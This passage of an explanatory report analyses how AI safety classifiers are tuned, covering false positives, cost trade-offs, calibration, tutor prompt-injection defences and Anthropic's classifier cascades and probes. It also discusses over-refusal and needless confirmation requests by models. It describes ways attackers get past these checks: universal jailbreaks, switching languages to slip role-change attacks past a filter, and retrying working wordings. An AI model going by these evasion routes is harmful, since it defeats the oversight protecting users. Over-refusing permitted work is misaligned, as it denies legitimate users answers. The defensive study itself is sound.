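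None of those 20 behaviours was over-refusal. The closest was asking the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The previous model did this in 45.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 22.6 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 17.6. This is only one result, but it suggests that the method can forecast friction as well as harm. OpenAI says it could simulate any property of a deployed model. The method can't measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, but a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, is well above that limit.

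Estimating over-refusal would require a grader that can apply the policy well enough to recognise requests the system should have answered. The simulation would also have to include the separate classifiers, since the GPT-5.6 forecasts cover only what the model itself writes. An operator can test a check that looks only at prompts by running it on stored requests, without the simulation. Testing output checks requires the simulation because a new model may phrase its answers differently and trigger the classifier more or less often.

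Even then, the sample would miss many professional users. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the coding tool Codex and from other companies' software. They also simulated only one reply per conversation, so they couldn't see whether a refused user rewords the question or gives up.

### Requests, sessions, users and tasks

Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.05% of all requests, and all of those requests come from microbiologists, whose questions make up 0.5% of traffic. The rate that microbiologists meet is

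0.05% ÷ 0.5% = 10%.

Suppose a safety check wrongly refuses one in ten questions from one profession and none from anyone else. Its overall error rate can still be as low as one in 2,000 requests. An operator who publishes only the overall rate would be reporting truthfully, but readers couldn't see the burden on that profession.

The rate also depends on whether the operator counts wrong flags per request or over a series of requests. If each request has a probability *p* of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, the probability of at least one wrong flag in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

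| Unit | If *p* = 0.05% | If *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 0.05% | 10% |
| A session of 10 requests | 0.5% | 65% |
| An agent's task of 40 checked actions | 2.0% | 98.5% |
| A user who makes 200 requests a month | 9.5% | Almost 100% |

In practice, flags aren't independent, because someone working on a pathogen will ask about it repeatedly. Five hundred wrong flags might mean that 500 people each lost one answer or that 10 people each lost 50. The count per request is the same in both cases, so an operator also needs to know how many users the check flagged and how often it flagged each one.

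The units diverge further when users reword refused requests. If a user gets an answer on the third attempt, the system refused two-thirds of the requests, but the task still succeeded. The request refusal rate overstates the work lost, and the task failure rate leaves out the time spent rewording. Approval rates for an agent's actions can hide a similar burden, since each prompt interrupts the user even if they always approve.

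Anthropic's figures for its first classifiers and its latest system use different units. The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues found with the first classifiers is a share of conversations, while the 0.05% rate for the latest system is a share of requests. In eight-message conversations, 0.05% per request would mean a flag in about 0.4% of conversations if the flags were independent, so the two results don't show a sevenfold improvement. The conversations also came only from users of the free and Pro versions of Claude's app, so they are weak evidence about laboratories or software companies that reach the model in other ways.

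### When harmful requests are rare

Take a million requests of which 10 are harmful, and a check that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate ones. It will correctly flag 9 or 10 requests and wrongly flag about 500. The share of flags that are correct, the precision, is

*πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*),

where *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate. Here the precision is 1.9%, so roughly 53 out of every 54 flagged requests are legitimate. With 1,000 harmful requests in the million, the same check would be right about two-thirds of the time. With only 10, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before half the flags were correct.

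A check with low precision can still be worth using, since stopping nine attempts to make a weapon may justify 500 wrongful refusals. But a flag from such a check is weak evidence on its own, and an operator who suspends accounts after one flag will mostly suspend innocent people. Precision can also vary a lot from day to day, because harmful requests tend to come in bursts, and one attacker may send thousands.

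The false positive rate is easier to estimate when few requests are harmful. When nearly all flags are wrong, the share of traffic that a check flags is only slightly higher than its false positive rate, and reviewers can correct for the difference by reading the flagged requests. They can't measure the false negative rate this way, because in this example the check misses one harmful request for every two million requests it screens, which is too many to read. Operators have to estimate missed harm from attacks that they or hired testers make.

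### How large a sample needs to be

To estimate a rate *p* to within a fraction *d* of its value, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

*n* = 1.96² (1 − *p*) / (*p* *d*²)

legitimate requests. For a rate of 0.05% and a margin of one-fifth, this comes to about 190,000 requests, of which the check would flag around 96. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of flags. Sharma and colleagues' increase came from only about 19 conversations, and chance alone could easily have turned that count into 11 or 30.

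For microbiologists facing a 10% rate, the same formula gives fewer than 900 requests. Measuring the worst-affected group directly takes far fewer requests than estimating the average for everyone, provided the operator can find that group's requests. A random sample would need about 180,000 requests to include 900 from that group. These figures assume independent requests, so a tester who takes several from each user will need more.

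### Benchmarks of Claude Fable 5

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how independent evaluators ran into several of these problems at once in 2026 when they tried to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5, had classifiers that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Developers who connected their own software got a refusal unless they had switched on the same fallback.

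Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another evaluator, reported that the classifiers stopped nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Exam questions are a poor sample of what users ask, so neither figure is the rate at which users' own requests were flagged. But the questions are legitimate, so to an honest user each flag was a false positive.

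Vals AI scored its tests twice, once with the fallback answers and once with every refusal as a failure.

| Vals AI's score for Fable 5 | With fallback answers | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The classifiers seem to have had almost no effect on the overall index, but they dropped Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The 37.6-point gap also means that they diverted at least 37.6% of the science questions, since Opus 4.8 answered that many correctly in Fable 5's place, and without this fallback a scientist would have received none of those answers.

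The scores don't measure how much better Fable 5 would have done on the questions it never received. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The 5.2-point difference may be partly a loss of quality, but the two groups contained different tasks, and one may have been harder. To measure the loss properly, someone with access to the unfiltered model would have to run both models on the same flagged tasks.

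### Costs that never appear as a refusal

A fallback can also hide a false positive from the person it affects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. An ordinary user who didn't check the log might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at biology. Such a case would count as a success in a live refusal rate, so an operator needs to report fallbacks separately and compare the quality of the two models' answers.

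Complaints and appeals are an incomplete measure because they come only from people who notice a problem, believe the system is wrong and take the trouble to say so. Their number also depends on how easy the form is to find. They still help reveal new kinds of mistake, because a user who appeals can explain the purpose of a request, which the classifier had to infer.

People who leave don't appear in later figures. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The foundation never sent its prompts, so no classifier flagged them. Departures can also make a check look better. If half of the microbiologists in the earlier example gave up on the service, the overall false positive rate would fall from 0.05% to about 0.025%, even though the check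 had not improved.

An operator can measure the burden on legitimate users by tracking whether those flagged by a check finish their tasks and return the next week. Comparing users whose legitimate requests scored just above the threshold with those whose requests scored just below it is fairer than comparing flagged users with everyone else, because people with unusual requests may behave differently anyway. Requests near the threshold are much alike, but the check stopped only the ones above it, so if those users abandon their tasks more often, the refusal is probably the reason. This comparison doesn't require switching the check off for anyone, but it measures only the effect of borderline refusals. Users whose plainly innocent requests scored far above the threshold may be even less likely to come back.

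## How is one setting chosen from many?

An operator who has measured misses, false blocks and delay can discard any setting that is worse than another on at least one of these measures and better on none, but several settings usually remain. Suppose a hypothetical service receives a million requests a month, 10 of them harmful, and its check has three settings left to choose from.

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked |
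|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.02% | 8 | 200 |
| B | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| C | 94% | 1% | 9.4 | 10,000 |

The 9.4 figure is an average over many months. The operator can choose among A, B and C by capping the burden on users, by setting a minimum level of safety, by weighting and adding up the drawbacks of each, or by finding the point where further safety starts to require a much larger increase in burden.

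### Caps and floors

With a cap on false positives and delay, the operator catches as much harm as possible within it:

minimise FNR(*τ*) subject to FPR(*τ*) ≤ *α* and *D*(*τ*) ≤ *L*,

where *α* is the highest acceptable false positive rate, *D* is the average added delay and *L* is the longest acceptable delay. Anthropic does something similar when it fixes a flag rate before comparing how robust its classifiers are.

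An operator can monitor a cap on false positives in ordinary traffic, but a small change in the cap can change which setting is chosen. Lowering the cap from 0.1% to 0.09% changes the choice from B to A and doubles the number of harmful requests missed. A cap of 1% leads to C, which stops one more harmful request than B every two or three months but blocks 9,000 more legitimate requests a month. The method does not test whether that benefit justifies the extra blocking.

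Caps on delay can have equally abrupt effects. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a filter for Chinese legal and compliance questions that uses a slower model whenever a fast one isn't confident enough. Chen sets the required confidence by minimising errors, with an extra penalty for false positives, under a cap on average delay. On stored data, requiring 70% confidence took 11.5 ms on average and wrongly flagged six of 238 legitimate questions, while requiring 80% took 14.3 ms and flagged none. A cap of 12 ms would therefore have caused six false alarms that a cap of 15 ms avoids. However, the stored-data test left out part of the work, and in live use the 70% setting took 41.6 ms, which exceeds both caps.

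A cap on false alarms also holds only for traffic that resembles the operator's test data. Chen's filter flagged 0.4% of legitimate questions in its own field but 19.8% of the safe questions in a broader safety test.

Turning the problem round gives a safety floor:

minimise FPR(*τ*) subject to FNR(*τ*) ≤ *β*,

where *β* is the largest acceptable share of missed harm. If delay varies between settings, the operator can count it as part of the burden. Caps and floors are both forms of the ε-constraint method, which minimises one quantity and limits the others. Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, list it among the standard ways to pick a point on a frontier.

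A floor on recall makes sense when the operator can't accept more than a known amount of harm, but a slightly higher floor may cause far more false blocks. With a floor of 90%, the operator would choose B, but raising it to 91% would mean choosing C, which has ten times as many false blocks. High floors are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 99%, a tester must run 299 harmful prompts typical of what attackers will send, and the check must catch all of them.

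The operator must also decide how reliably the risk should stay below the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares two guarantees. One keeps the risk below the limit on average across the calibration datasets an operator could draw, and the other keeps it there for all but a small, chosen share of those datasets. The second guarantee is stricter, so it needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data. It is most useful where a single failure would cause serious harm, but operators often have the fewest real examples of such cases.

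Some methods limit the total risk instead of judging each case alone. *Safety Game* (2025) describes one that chooses a mixture of candidate answers whose combined expected risk stays within a set limit. It can include an answer with a 15% estimated chance of being unsafe if the rest of the mixture is safe enough, whereas a strict threshold would discard that answer. This may be sensible for swearing, but it is a poor way to handle instructions for a nerve agent, because safe answers elsewhere don't reduce the harm from those instructions.

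### Putting a price on each error

The weighted-sum method adds everything up in one unit, such as dollars. The expected cost per request is

*J* = *π* · FNR · *M* + (1 − *π*) · FPR · *K* + *vD*,

where *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *M* is the cost of a miss, *K* is the cost of a false block, *v* is the value of a second of a user's time and *D* is the delay in seconds. The operator picks the setting with the lowest *J*.

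If the check can also send cases for review, each review needs a penalty too, or the policy with the lowest total penalty may be to review everything. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) includes a review penalty in its study of checks on documents that attackers may have planted. It leaves the choice of the ratio *M*/*K* to whoever governs the system and tests values of 1, 5, 10 and 20.

The formula also shows when to stop tightening. Write Δ*R* for the rise in recall from one setting to the next, and Δ*F* and Δ*D* for the rises in false positive rate and delay. Tightening lowers the expected cost as long as

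*π* · Δ*R* · *M* > (1 − *π*) · Δ*F* · *K* + *v* · Δ*D*.

The left side is the expected harm averted, and the right side is the added cost of false blocks and waiting. Legal standards of proportion involve a similar comparison. Solving for *M* gives the break-even harm, the cost of a miss at which the stricter setting just pays for itself:

*M*\* = [(1 − *π*) · Δ*F* · *K* + *v* · Δ*D*] / (*π* · Δ*R*).

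Moving from A to B blocks about 800 more legitimate requests and stops one more harmful one. Moving from B to C blocks about 9,000 more legitimate requests and stops 0.4 more harmful ones, or about 22,500 false blocks per extra harmful request stopped. If a false block costs $0.50 and delay doesn't change, moving from A to B saves money when a missed harmful request costs more than about $400, and moving from B to C saves money when it costs more than about $11,250. B is therefore the cheapest of the three when a miss costs between those amounts.

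For a threshold that can take any value, the rule becomes a condition on the curve of recall against false positives. At the best point, the slope of that curve is

d*R*/d*F* = (1 − *π*)*K* / (*πM*).

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, gives an equivalent condition for medical tests. Another medical study, *Automated Assessment of Cardiovascular Sufficiency Using Non-Invasive Physiological Data*, draws the condition as a straight line joining points of equal expected cost. The best threshold is where such a line just touches the curve. If a miss costs $2,000, the line's slope is 25, so tightening the check is worthwhile only while each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least 25 points of recall. Moving from A to B adds 125 points of recall per extra point of false positives, but moving from B to C adds only 4.4.

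Now suppose the check delays every request by 200 ms, whichever setting the operator uses. Over a million requests, users wait about 56 hours in total, which costs about $1,111 if their time is worth $20 an hour. The table gives the total monthly cost for three estimates of the harm from a miss.

| Harm per miss | No check | A | B | C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2,000 | $1,611 | $1,811 | $6,231 | A |
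| $2,000 | $20,000 | $5,211 | $3,611 | $7,311 | B |
| $20,000 | $200,000 | $41,211 | $21,611 | $18,111 | C |

A hundredfold increase in the harm estimate moves the choice from the loosest setting to the strictest. All three settings add the same delay, so the delay affects only whether to run the check at all. Running it is worthwhile once a miss costs more than about $150. The delay would also affect the choice of setting if A could run alongside the main model and add no wait, while B and C needed a slower classifier. The break-even harm for moving from A to B would then rise from $400 to about $1,511.

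The other estimates matter just as much. If a false block costs $5 instead of $0.50, the break-even harms, counting only false blocks, rise tenfold. If 100 requests in the million are harmful instead of 10, they fall to about a tenth of their original values.

### Prices that nobody chose

A rule for choosing a setting implies error costs even if it doesn't state any. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the standard result that ranking cases by how much more likely the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent produces the best possible test under a false positive cap, a recall floor or any set of error costs. With such a ranking, these methods differ only in where they put the threshold. An operator who picks B to meet a cap acts as if a miss cost between $400 and $11,250, even if no one has discussed the figure.

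A default formula can imply a much stranger cost for a miss. Youden's index, popular in medicine, picks the threshold that maximizes recall minus the false positive rate. Smits shows that this treats one miss as equivalent to (1 − *π*)/*π* false alarms, although the formula appears to weight both errors equally. In the example, the index selects C, and the implied cost of a miss is about 100,000 false blocks, or $50,000. If harmful requests became ten times as common, the implied cost would fall to about $5,000, although each miss would do as much damage as before.

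A weighted sum can also fail to select a setting on the frontier. Suppose a fourth setting catches 91% of harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones. Moving from B to this setting adds about 40,000 false blocks for each extra harmful request stopped, while moving from it to C adds only about 16,700. Anyone who accepts the first trade would also accept the second, so no choice of weights selects the fourth setting. A 0.5% cap on false positives would select it.

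### Looking for a bend in the curve

An operator who can't price the harm may plot misses against false positives and look for the *knee*, the point beyond which a little more safety costs a great deal. Giovannelli and colleagues note that the field has no widely accepted quantitative definition of one. A common version draws a straight line between the two ends of the frontier and picks the setting farthest from it. If *F* is the false positive rate and *m* the share of harm missed, this means minimising

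(*F* − *F*ₘᵢₙ)/(*F*ₘₐₓ − *F*ₘᵢₙ) + (*m* − *m*ₘᵢₙ)/(*m*ₘₐₓ − *m*ₘᵢₙ).

The sum is 1 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C, so the knee is at B. Suppose the operator adds an extreme setting, Z, that catches 99% of harmful requests but blocks 20% of legitimate ones. Few operators would run Z, but including it extends both axes. B's sum becomes 0.48 and C's becomes 0.31, so the knee moves to C. If the operator then plots false positives on a logarithmic scale, a natural choice for rates between 0.02% and 20%, the knee moves back to B.

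The knee moves because the method is equivalent to a weighted sum, with weights set by the ends of the chart. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) explains the general case, and *Universal and Automatic Elbow Detection for Learning the Effective Number of Components* (2023) derives the same form for a related problem. On the line from A to C, there are 7,000 false blocks for each harmful request stopped, which implies that a miss costs $3,500. Adding Z, a setting that few would use, and drawing the line from A to Z instead raises the ratio to about 105,000 and the implied cost fifteenfold, to about $53,000.

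Switching from percentages to fractions doesn't move a knee defined by this formula. But an operator who picks the knee by eye may pick a different one if an axis is stretched, as *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) warns. Other definitions of the middle of a frontier also depend on units. In a three-objective example from *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018), tripling two of the scales changes which of five points is most central.

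Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp make the result less sensitive by first cutting off the ends of the frontier, where a slight gain on one measure requires too large a loss on another. This would remove Z, but someone has to decide how much loss on one measure is acceptable for a given gain on another.

The setting at the curve's knee is a reasonable choice when the curve bends so sharply that almost any plausible estimate of harm would lead to the same choice. In the example, B is the best of the original three settings over a 28-fold range of harm estimates. A decision-maker learns more from that range than from a knee marked on a chart.

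### Letting software search

Checks often have several adjustable parts, and testing every combination takes time. Abdulkadir treats the choice of setting as an automatic search for the lowest weighted score. He added four safety instructions, each of which he could switch on or off, and a filter with three modes to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available model. This gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 settings.

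Abdulkadir first tested the whole grid on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. He then used Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Optuna ran 24 trials with 10 prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested its best five settings on all 150 prompts. The score to minimise was

0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmless prompts with flagged answers + 0.1 × delay,

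with each term normalised.

With no safeguards, 48% of the malware requests and 98% of the jailbreaks succeeded. Optuna's best setting combined some of the safety instructions with the filter that replaces any answer scoring 0.5 or more, and it did about as well as the best settings in the full grid. Abdulkadir reports that the search took about a tenth of the grid's evaluations and an eighth of its running time. The evaluation count seems to leave out the retests. With those included, the search used 1,470 prompts, about a fifth of the grid's 7,200.

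Even the safest settings in the published results let through at least 88% of the jailbreaks and at least 38% of the malware requests. Even the fall from 48% to 38% for malware could be chance, because with only 50 prompts the margin of error around 48% is about 14 percentage points either way. One combination of safety instructions, used without the filter, appeared to raise malware success to 60%, which may also be chance.

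The score was also a poor measure of the burden on users. It counted harmless prompts whose answers the classifier flagged as harmful, rather than harmless prompts that the system refused, so a setting that refused nearly everything might have scored well. The filter took about 0.1 seconds and the model took roughly 7 to 9 seconds to write an answer, so the delay term mostly favored shorter answers.

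Abdulkadir acknowledges using the same classifier to filter the answers and judge the results. The filter should therefore have looked almost perfect, yet the classifier still counted about 90% of jailbreaks as successes with the filter on. It scores the prompt and answer together, so the prompt may have raised the score even when the answer was a refusal. Searching more settings wouldn't fix this, because Optuna can only minimise the score it receives.

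### Choosing a check for a programming tutor

A tutoring program should help students find their own mistakes without handing over the finished code. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, tested ways to stop students from getting a tutor to break this rule. The test used 480 synthetic queries in English and Portuguese, of which 369 were attacks and 111 legitimate questions.

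Maiorano's own pipeline looks for 30 suspicious text patterns, separates the student's text from the tutor's instructions and checks the format of the output. It can also detect repeated attempts, but the test used single messages and couldn't measure that. He compared it with Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier, and NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA software that used GPT-4.1 to judge each query in this test. He then ran a sensitivity sweep over eleven thresholds for Prompt Guard and three configurations of NeMo. The table shows a selection.

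| Defence | Attacks that got through | Legitimate queries blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 ms |
| Text patterns only | 69.7% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Maiorano's full pipeline | 46.3% | 0% | 2.50 ms |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.031 | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% | about 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.99 | 65.3% | 0% | about 74 ms |
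| NeMo, balanced | 0% | 16.2% | 1,471 ms |
| NeMo, permissive | 2.4% | 0% | about 1,700 ms |

The choice depends heavily on the limits the operator sets. If the operator caps false positives at 1% and delay at 10 ms, the full pipeline is best. If the delay cap rises to 100 ms, Prompt Guard at 0.05 is best. If the operator instead wants to stop at least 95% of attacks with as few false positives as possible, the best choice is NeMo's permissive configuration, which takes well over a second and costs money for every query.

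Maiorano argues that Prompt Guard can't match the pipeline's error rates while staying fast, but in his own sweep, Prompt Guard set to 0.05 let through fewer attacks than the pipeline and also blocked no legitimate queries. The pipeline is still about 72 ms faster, but a student waiting for a written explanation would hardly notice the difference.

The pipeline missed 171 attacks, but they may have done no harm. When Maiorano sent them to a working tutor, the model provider's filter stopped 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. He found no leaked code with an automated count, but warns that it could miss subtle leaks. In the marginal rule, *M* should be the harm that remains after every later safeguard. If *M* is close to zero, a stricter first check adds burden for almost no benefit.

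### Thresholds that fail on new data

Maiorano set Prompt Guard's threshold of 0.031 on separate calibration data, aiming for at most 1% false positives, but got 3.6% in the main test. If the 480 test queries were 80% of the total, as the study's description suggests, the calibration data held only about 28 legitimate queries. One false positive among 28 would be 3.6%, so meeting the target showed only that the classifier made no false positives on a very small sample. A threshold of 0.05 gave no false positives among the 111 legitimate test queries, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to 2.67%. An operator who chose 0.05 because of this sweep would be tuning on the test data and would need new queries to check the choice.

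A threshold chosen and tested on the same data always appears to meet its target. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) makes this point about a 5% limit on misses. For a fairer test, it chooses the threshold on a random half of the data and tests it on the other half, and does this 500 times.

Conformal calibration builds the uncertainty from a small sample into the threshold. In its usual form, the operator sorts the scores of *n* legitimate requests from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position

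⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If new legitimate requests come from the same source, the chance of wrongly flagging one is then at most *α*, averaged over possible calibration samples. A 1% target needs at least 99 legitimate requests. With 28, the formula asks for the 29th score, which doesn't exist, so the sample can't support any threshold that flags requests.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) compares conformal calibration with ordinary calibration for models that screen email for phishing. When the target was to flag no more than 1% of legitimate emails, the ordinary methods missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average, while conformal calibration stayed within it. For a service that screens 50,000 legitimate emails a day, even a rise from 1% to 1.5% would give analysts 250 more emails to read each day.

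Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. If 200 thresholds were all exactly at the risk limit, about ten would pass a test with a 5% error rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore includes a correction for multiple tests. One such correction tests the thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure.

More elaborate tuning may also bring little improvement on new data. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) jointly tuned an input filter and a selective review of answers. At the same rate of refusing harmless requests, the combination did slightly better than the input filter alone on the evaluation data, but not consistently on data held back from tuning.

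### Attackers who adapt

Statistical guarantees usually assume that future requests resemble past ones. This is often roughly true of legitimate users, but attackers change their methods when they fail. Maiorano's pipeline missed 25.1% of English attacks and 73.5% of Portuguese ones, including every Portuguese attempt to give the tutor a new role. A student who discovered this could switch languages, and a safety floor based on the mixed-language test would then no longer hold. A cap on false positives would be largely unaffected, because honest students would have no reason to change how they write.

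Attackers can also retry. Suppose all ten harmful requests in the invented example come from one person who needs only a single answer. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping all ten is recall to the tenth power, *R*¹⁰, which is 11% at A, 35% at B and 54% at C. Moving from B to C raises recall by only 4 percentage points but the chance of stopping this attacker by 19. The operator should therefore count harm per attacker when one success is enough, and per answer when each answer adds to the damage. In practice attempts aren't independent, and someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it. Tightening the threshold won't stop that wording if it also gets past the stricter setting.

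### Rare catastrophes

If one missed request in a million leads to an attack that costs $10 billion, the expected cost of a miss is $10,000, and B is slightly better than C. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected cost is $100,000 and C is much better. No operator can measure such small probabilities from its traffic, so a weighted sum gives a precise answer based on a guess. A safety floor has the same problem, because someone still has to choose between 90%, 94% and 99%.

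The break-even harm makes the guess easier to discuss. For a $10 billion catastrophe, C is better than B if more than about one missed request in 900,000 would lead to it. People who disagree widely about the probability may still agree on whether it is higher than that. An operator who considers such a disaster unacceptable at any price can first set a floor for those requests, then use caps or prices to choose among the settings that meet it.

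## Can better design reduce the cost of the same protection?

Choosing a setting gets the most out of an operator's existing check. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much redesigning a check can save, because Anthropic rebuilt them between 2025 and 2026 and published the error rates and compute use of each version.

These classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tunes to recognise dangerous requests and answers. They are named after a "constitution", a list of rules about what to permit and block. For instance, the rules on chemical weapons permit high-school chemistry but not the purification of restricted chemicals. Another model writes harmful and harmless examples based on the rules, software translates and rephrases them, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, Anthropic edits the rules and generates new examples.

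### What the 2025 figures measured

Sharma and colleagues built their first prototype to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that draws out detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. But the prototype was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

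The researchers then listed many more kinds of permitted content, made the training examples more varied, built the classifiers from a smaller model and reset the thresholds. The new version's rules covered the same weapons, but it wrongly refused only about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the recorded attacks got past it. Loosening a threshold can reduce refusals but can't make a check catch more attacks, so at least part of this improvement came from design. However, nobody had yet tried to invent attacks against the new version.

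The figures Anthropic usually quotes come from a version with narrower rules that covered only chemical weapons. That version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Result | What it was measured on |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | Machine-generated attacks aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions |
| Computing rose by 23.7% | An estimate from the cost per token on a random sample of Claude.ai queries |
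| Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 random conversations from free and Pro users of Claude.ai |

The starting figure of 86% is high partly because the researchers discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. Anthropic's announcement gives the size of the test as 10,000 prompts, while the paper attributes the result to attacks held out from training, of which it had 5,681. In either case, the attacks were fixed in advance. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a similar system for a week in February 2025, four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

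The rise in refusals was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, as one would expect from a chemical-weapons filter.

Sharma and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed caps, as in the first method of the previous section. They allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench's harder prompts, and capped the false positive rate on single WildChat questions at 5%. Under fixed caps like these, classifiers that were larger or trained on more data caught more attacks.

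### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers had exploited the fact that the answer classifier didn't have access to the prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the prompt and then rescores the conversation as each new batch of tokens appears. It reuses earlier calculations instead of reprocessing the whole conversation each time. They found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training.

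To compare the two designs fairly, the researchers set each one's thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, or the ten highest-scoring in every 10,000. Otherwise, a classifier could seem better only because it was set more strictly.

Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against the older pair and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power because a larger model processed the answers. The next two changes were meant to reduce the computing power needed.

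### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade saves computing because most conversations are so plainly harmless that its cheap first stage can pass them alone. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages per conversation and *e* is the share escalated, the average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂.

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the second stage's cost as 1,

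*C* = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433,

and the first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or about 77%, of the total. The supposedly cheap classifier is the main expense because it runs on everything. Halving the share escalated would save only about 12% of the total, while halving the first stage's price would save 38%.

According to the formula, running the second stage on all traffic takes 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger reduction, a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but they attribute a factor of 3 to an updated second-stage classifier alone, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade. The difference from 2.3 may come from rounding, or from escalated conversations being longer than average. Either way, newer models and better engineering reduced compute more than the cascade did, and an operator who copied only the two-stage structure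 should expect to use roughly half the compute rather than a fifth.

A strict cascade refuses a conversation only if both stages flag it. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed that of the second stage, and the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone. But an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the better classifier. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second 95%, and their errors are independent, the cascade catches

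0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%.

Anthropic's researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, and relied on the second stage to clear the harmless cases that the first had flagged.

If an answer has to pause while the second stage decides, escalating 10% of conversations will hardly change the average wait but will noticeably raise the 95th percentile.

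### A first stage that costs almost nothing

Since the first stage was most of the bill, the next step was to replace it with an activation probe. A linear probe multiplies each of the main model's internal values, called activations, by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*,

where *a*ₜ holds the activations at token *t*, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. The higher *z*ₜ is, the more likely the probe rates the conversation to be harmful. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had found that such probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. The 2026 probe reads every layer, which worked better than reading a few.

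A probe that gives a score at every token has many chances to be wrong. If each token had a one in 100,000 chance of a freak high score, and a single one was enough to stop the answer, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers would be cut off. The researchers therefore average the scores over the latest 16 tokens during training:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose the probe fires when the average score over 16 tokens exceeds 0, ordinary tokens score −4, and one harmless word happens to score +10. The average rises only to (10 − 15 × 4)/16, or about −3.1, so the probe doesn't fire. A harmful passage in which every token scores +3 does trigger it, because the high scores persist. Smoothing also makes the probe slower, and in this example it fires only at the tenth harmful token. Cunningham and colleagues found that windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks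 succeed.

In live use, a running average replaces the window:

*m*ₜ = *α* · *z*ₜ + (1 − *α*) · *m*ₜ₋₁,

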